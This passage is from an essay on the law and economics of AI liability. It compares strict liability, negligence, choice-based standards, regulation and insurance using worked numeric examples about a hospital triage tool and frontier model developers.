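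Strict liability leads the firm to maximize the benefit to everyone. The firm pays for every injury, so its profit has the same formula as that benefit.

Under negligence, the court asks only whether the firm made the $1 check. The firm makes it and owes nothing when a robot hurts someone. The third route now earns the firm $1 a trip, or $1,000 a day, so the firm runs it even though it causes $2,000 a day in expected injuries. In the model's terms, the firm adds uses until one more is worth only x*, because it ignores the expected harm p(x*)h. Overuse is therefore greatest for activities that stay dangerous even when people are careful.

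The gap arises because courts leave the amount of activity out of the standard of care. Shavell thinks they do so because they would otherwise have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, which takes far more knowledge than deciding whether someone drove carefully. He expects courts to include activity where they can easily tell how much of it there ought to be. A legislature could also keep negligence and charge the firm $2 per trip, which is another form of the flat charge on every use.

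These results concern strangers, but patients are more like customers. If diners knew the risk of food poisoning at each restaurant, they would avoid the dirty ones, and restaurants would be careful without any liability. If diners knew only the average risk, a negligence rule would work, but a rule of no liability would not. If they misjudged the average, only strict liability would lead them to buy the right number of meals. Emergency patients seldom choose their triage desk, and hardly any know its error rate, so they are much like the diners who misjudge the risk. Even strict liability works imperfectly for them, because no payment makes up for a death.

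### Is deployment a matter of care or activity?

A hospital that switches on a triage tool might raise its activity level from zero to 10,000 uses a year. Under a choice-based standard, courts would ask whether the hospital should have deployed the tool at all, which would fill a gap in negligence law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for the most advanced AI, argues that courts can't ask this in negligence cases because they examine only the precautions someone might have added. He says they therefore can't hold a developer liable when its model behaves dangerously in ways that no known precaution would prevent.

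Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Releasing a model despite a serious remaining danger can be described as too much activity or as carelessness about what to release, and he finds the second description more natural. Courts have also condemned such choices. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket on a ground if playing there inevitably creates a substantial risk.

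Ramakrishnan accepts that judges keep some choices from juries. Few judges would let a jury condemn a truck driver for taking a longer, prettier road to the shops, though the extra miles endanger pedestrians for little benefit. He thinks social norms explain this, because people accept the ordinary risks of driving but not the release of a model that might behave dangerously.

He is right that courts can judge the decision to deploy, and the law of negligent selection rests on the same idea. Weil's objection still has some force in closer cases. A drug that nobody should take is easy to judge, but the triage switch is sound if it saves $110 a patient and unsound if it saves $90. To tell which, a court needs the tool's miss rate, the nurses' miss rate, the cost of a miss and the value of the time saved.

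### The triage tool under five rules

The tool causes $600 of expected harm per patient and the nurses cause $500, so switching to the tool is worthwhile only if it saves more than $100 per patient. One hospital would save $60 per patient and another $150. This example assumes that each hospital keeps what it saves, that its nurses are as careful as the law requires, and that every patient who is missed sues and can prove causation. The last assumption sets aside the problem of overlapping errors.

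| Rule | Liability per patient with nurses | Liability per patient with the tool | Hospital that saves $60 | Hospital that saves $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence that checks only care | $0 | $0 | Switches, wrongly | Switches, rightly |
| Strict liability for AI errors only | $0 | $600 | Declines, rightly | Declines, wrongly |
| Strict liability for AI and nurse errors | $500 | $600 | Declines, rightly | Switches, rightly |
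| Choice test, no mistakes by courts | $0 | $600 if the switch is unsound, otherwise $0 | Declines, rightly | Switches, rightly |
| Choice test, courts condemn a sound switch 30% of the time | $0 | $600 if unsound, $180 if sound | Declines, rightly | Declines, wrongly |

A negligence rule that checks only whether the hospital took care lets the first hospital keep $60 per patient while its patients lose an average of $100 each, a net loss of $400,000 over a year. Strict liability that covers only AI errors leads the second hospital to give up a net gain of $500,000. It would even deter a hospital from using a tool that missed only 0.5% of patients, unless the tool saved more than $250 a patient in labour.

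Making the hospital pay for every missed illness, whoever missed it, leads to the right decision in both cases because the hospital's liability with and without the tool differs by exactly the harm the tool adds. A choice test leads to the same decisions if courts apply it perfectly. But if courts misjudge the sound switch 30% of the time, its expected liability is $180, which is more than the $150 it saves. The break-even error rate is 25%, which courts could easily exceed because bad outcomes sway jurors so much.

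The size of the damages matters as much as the error rate. A court could order the hospital to pay only for the harm that switching added, for instance by giving each of the 120 missed patients a sixth of their loss. The second hospital would then go ahead, because mistaken verdicts would cost it only $30 a patient on average. But smaller damages also deter unsound decisions less. If courts caught only half of the unsound decisions, the first hospital would expect to pay $50 and would switch to save $60, whereas with full damages it would expect to pay $300 and would keep its nurses.

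The comparison changes again when some patients never sue. If only one missed patient in five brings a claim, a hospital that is strictly liable for all errors pays $120 with the tool and $100 with the nurses. Switching adds only $20 in liability, so the first hospital switches when it shouldn't. Under an accurate choice test, it would still face the whole $120 and decline, because a hospital that fails the test is liable for all of the tool's misses, not just the added ones. This larger penalty can prevent a bad switch even when many patients don't sue, but not when suits are very rare. If only one missed patient in twenty sues, the hospital expects to pay $30 and switches.

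Strict liability is the neatest rule in the table, but its legal costs are high. Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. A hospital liable for all its nurses' misses would pay patients $5 million a year, so the system might spend another $5 million to prevent a deployment mistake that costs $400,000 or $500,000. That is an expensive way to get this one decision right, though strict liability also compensates patients and encourages every kind of improvement, and simple claims may settle cheaply.

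A choice test should produce fewer claims, but each should cost more to litigate because somebody has to prove what the hospital should have known. Some of that cost could be saved in cases like this, because the hospital made a single decision for all 120 patients and one careful finding about that decision could serve them all.

### When to act before anyone is hurt

Shavell's four grounds for choosing between liability and regulation were knowledge of the risk, ability to pay, the chance of a suit and running costs. His companion model puts the second and third into a formula. An injurer with assets y, whose victims sue with probability q, chooses care to minimise

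x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Under liability, an organisation treats the harm it might cause as no larger than its own assets and discounts it by the chance of escaping a lawsuit. Regulation avoids both problems, but a regulator who can't see each organisation's circumstances must set a single standard for everyone, which will be too strict for those who pose little risk and too lax for those who pose a lot. When Shavell combines the two, the regulator can set a lower standard than it would alone, and liability pushes the more dangerous organisations to take more care than the standard requires.

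A hospital knows its own patients, nurses and budget much better than a regulator does, and can usually pay a claim of $50,000 or even several million. The main problem on these four grounds is that patients may never discover that software misjudged them. This supports liability for the decision, plus rules that give patients evidence, such as the AI Act's duties to keep logs and tell patients about the tool. Regulators may still know things that hospitals don't, such as that a tool is failing everywhere. Shavell's extended model covers this case, in which regulation can correct a whole group that underestimates the same danger.

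Many small deployers could not pay for the harm they might do. Suppose a computer services firm with $2 million in assets lets an AI agent manage its clients' networks. The agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 million in damage, and a safeguard costing $10,000 a year would prevent it. The safeguard would avoid $50,000 of expected harm a year, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $2,000. It will therefore skip the safeguard under both strict liability and a choice test.

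Such a firm also tends to know little about a system that someone else built. Direct rules therefore suit it better than they suit a hospital, although the cost of following them is harder to bear for a business with few customers.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, could cause harm that exceeds any company's assets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Negligence gives it a reason to take more care, because doing so improves its chance of escaping liability. He adds that the company's own lawyers could then argue for stronger safeguards as protection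 against bankruptcy.

His more detailed example gives a developer with $5 billion in assets a choice of three safety regimes. Without any of them, the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe is 2%.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's own expected loss if strictly liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
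| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society as a whole would prefer the comprehensive regime, whose cost and expected harm total $400 million. But a strictly liable developer would choose the basic regime, because the cost of that regime plus the developer's own expected loss is $60 million, compared with $75 million and $205 million for the others.

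Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, but the figures support this only for the advanced regime. If courts required that regime, the developer would adopt it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the $60 million alternative. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy, so the stricter standard would leave everyone less safe. Even with no safeguards, the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, so no rule that only puts its assets at risk could justify spending $200 million.

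A developer that has already caused a disaster might gamble on another risky product to save itself, because it would have little left to lose. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence liability can't solve these problems alone. He wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to empower independent bodies to check that they do.

The case for regulating frontier developers is weaker on Shavell's criterion of who knows more, because the developers understand their models much better than any regulator does. This knowledge gap favours rules that require developers to find and share information over rules that prescribe particular safeguards.

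### Benefits that somebody else enjoys

Ramakrishnan's main argument for negligence over strict liability is that risky activities often have benefits that the people running them can't collect. Strict liability still makes them pay all the costs, so they do too little of these activities.

He gives the example of a chatbot that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose each answer is worth $2 to the person asking, the developer earns 10 cents from it, and the expected harm from misuse is 50 cents. The answers do more good than harm. A strictly liable developer would lose 40 cents on each answer and would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, answering would be reasonable, so the developer would owe nothing and would let the model answer.

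The chatbot fails to cover its costs only because its deployer can't charge for most of the good it does. This answers the objection that a business unable to pay for its damage should close, a view an English judge expressed in 1880 in a case about a dangerous machine.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, offers a better reply by combining strict liability with a subsidy. In principle, a subsidy of $1.90 an answer would work because the developer would receive the full $2 and would therefore answer whenever the benefit exceeded the harm.

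Ramakrishnan objects on practical grounds. A general grant for building models, however large, would not help, because the developer would still lose 40 cents on each of these answers. The subsidy would have to be tied to particular abilities in particular circumstances, and he doubts that any government could design that or that any legislature will soon try. His objection is persuasive for a model that millions of people use for thousands of purposes. But negligence has a similar difficulty, because a jury would have to estimate the same benefits to decide whether answering was reasonable.

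The argument from uncollected benefits is weaker for a hospital that uses one tool for one task. A safer triage tool mostly benefits patients, so the hospital can't collect much of that benefit directly. But if it is also liable for its nurses' misses, it owes less each time the tool catches an illness a nurse would have missed. The hospital then gains financially when patients do, without any subsidy. The uncollected benefits are a strong objection to strict liability for AI alone, but a much weaker one to strict liability for software and people alike.

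### Learning and testing

Early use of a tool produces knowledge that others can use for free. Suppose a hospital's nurses miss 1.0% of patients and a new tool is equally likely to miss 0.6% or 1.6%. Its expected miss rate is 1.1%, so a pilot with 1,000 patients adds one expected miss, or $50,000 of harm. But the pilot has an even chance of showing that the tool would prevent $2 million of harm to patients a year at this hospital alone, and other hospitals would learn the result.

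Strict liability that covered only the AI's errors would charge the hospital $550,000 for the pilot's expected misses and give it nothing for the illnesses the tool later caught. A choice test would also block the pilot if the court considered only expected harm. If the court also counted the value of the information the pilot would produce, it would treat a small, monitored pilot as reasonable even where full adoption was not. The court should also ask whether the hospital first ran the tool silently, without showing nurses its output, although only a live pilot can reveal whether nurses ignore the tool or trust it too much.

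Liability can also discourage testing. A company that studies its product's dangers creates evidence that it knew about them, which a plaintiff can use to seek punitive damages. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability reduces this problem only slightly, because evidence of fault would still raise awards. In one respect strict liability makes the problem worse, because research linking a product to an injury is more costly to a company that can't defend itself by showing it took reasonable care.

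The same concern arises when a developer decides how to release a model. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. If it keeps the model on its own servers, it has logs that could serve as evidence. Developers therefore have some incentive under either standard to choose the riskier option of publishing the model, but a court applying negligence can at least count that choice against them. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for companies that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that don't hire independent evaluators.

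The public may also learn more from negligence cases, since plaintiffs have to find out what went on inside the company. In a lawsuit over the suicide of teenager Adam Raine, his family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of a chatbot into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. A strict liability claim would give a family less reason to look for such evidence, although the prospect of punitive damages would still give them some.

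### Insurance

Most hospitals insure against lawsuits, so they pay premiums more often than damages. Insurance preserves the incentive only if the insurer can tell safe practice from unsafe practice. Suppose the hospital that saves $60 a patient by replacing nurses with the tool is strictly liable for all errors. An insurer that knew the error rates would charge $500 a patient with nurses and $600 with the tool, so the hospital would keep its nurses. If the insurer charged $550 either way, the hospital would switch to the tool to save the $60.

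In Shavell's model, an insurer that can't observe care sells only partial cover, so the customer keeps some reason to be careful. But that reason can be too weak. If the hospital paid a fifth of each claim itself, the tool would add $20 a patient to its costs, still less than the $60 it saved. Insurers could do better by asking for the results of a silent trial and by comparing claims across the hospitals they cover.

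Compulsory insurance helps with deployers who can't pay. If the computer services firm had to insure against the full $50 million, a fair premium would be about $50,000 a year without the safeguard and close to nothing with it, so the firm would buy the $10,000 safeguard. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, observe that European countries sometimes combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, and usually limit the types or amounts of damage covered. These limits make a risk easier to insure but leave victims to bear part of the harm.

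Insurers have to be willing to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses, drafted by the data company Verisk, that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. If a hospital's policy covered its nurses' mistakes but excluded its software's, the hospital would face much the same imbalance as under strict liability for AI alone, whichever standard the courts applied. Frontier developers have a harder problem, because people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that insurers can't easily price the risk, and no insurer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.

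### Ticking boxes

A deployer has no legal reason to do well at anything the standard of care leaves out. Shavell makes this point about research into safer technology, which courts seldom examine when they ask whether a firm was careful. It also applies to checklists. Suppose a law lists logs, notices and staff training, which together cost a hospital $5 a patient and avoid $2 of harm. Rerunning old test cases after each software update would cost $1 a patient and avoid $20 of harm, but it isn't on the list. If completing the list protected the hospital from lawsuits, it would pay for the listed measures and not rerun the tests.

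A hospital can comply with its main duties under the AI Act and still face a negligence claim, which gives it a reason to take useful precautions beyond those duties. But a standard that judges the decision to deploy can also become a checklist if courts accept a thick assessment file as proof of a good decision. Strict liability avoids this problem because the file doesn't affect what the hospital owes. It gives the hospital an incentive to take every precaution that is worth its cost, including those no court or regulator has thought of.

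### What the provider does

A deployer can choose a tool and monitor it, but usually only the provider can make it more accurate. Buiten and colleagues note that autonomous systems move control from users to producers, which may justify moving responsibility to producers too. Deployers' liability can still influence providers through the price they can charge for a tool. If a hospital pays for every miss, cutting the tool's miss rate from 1.2% to 1.1% saves the hospital $50 a patient, and a provider could charge for that improvement.

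Under a choice test, the value of the same improvement depends on how much the hospital saves by switching. Cutting the extra harm from $100 to $50 a patient turns an unsound switch into a sound one for the hospital that saves $60. The hospital that saves $150 already had a sound reason to switch, so the improvement brings it no legal benefit. That changes if a more accurate rival is for sale at a similar price, because a careful hospital would then have to consider buying it. A choice test therefore puts more pressure on providers when they compete.

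### How liability has changed behaviour

Evidence about AI itself is thin. In *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?* (2022), Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues report an experiment with more than 1,000 American managers, some of whom were randomly chosen to read about AI regulation. One version of the text included a reminder that tort law already applies. Managers who read about regulation said they were less likely to adopt AI, but they attached more importance to its safety and planned to spend more on preparing an AI strategy. The study measured intentions, and it tested regulation in general more than any particular liability rule. It also doesn't show whether the managers would give up good uses or bad ones.

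Medical devices offer evidence of how companies actually behave. Around 1990 a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt after its product failed, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. Several large suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that patents for implants fell by roughly a third compared with other medical technologies. The case combines two of the problems that AI raises: the company at fault couldn't pay, and the lawsuits drove away a supplier that the whole industry needed.

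Vaccines followed a similar course in the United States. Ramakrishnan cites research that found vaccine development flourished after Congress shielded manufacturers from most lawsuits.

More liability can also encourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that after some American states limited how much injured patients could recover from doctors and hospitals, inventors there patented fewer medical devices. The drop was largest in the specialties where patients sue most. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for equipment that makes their work safer. This is the closer parallel for a hospital choosing a triage tool, since it concerns the liability of those who use a technology. It suggests that shielding hospitals from claims could reduce demand for the safest tools, at least where hospitals are also liable for what their staff do without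 those tools.
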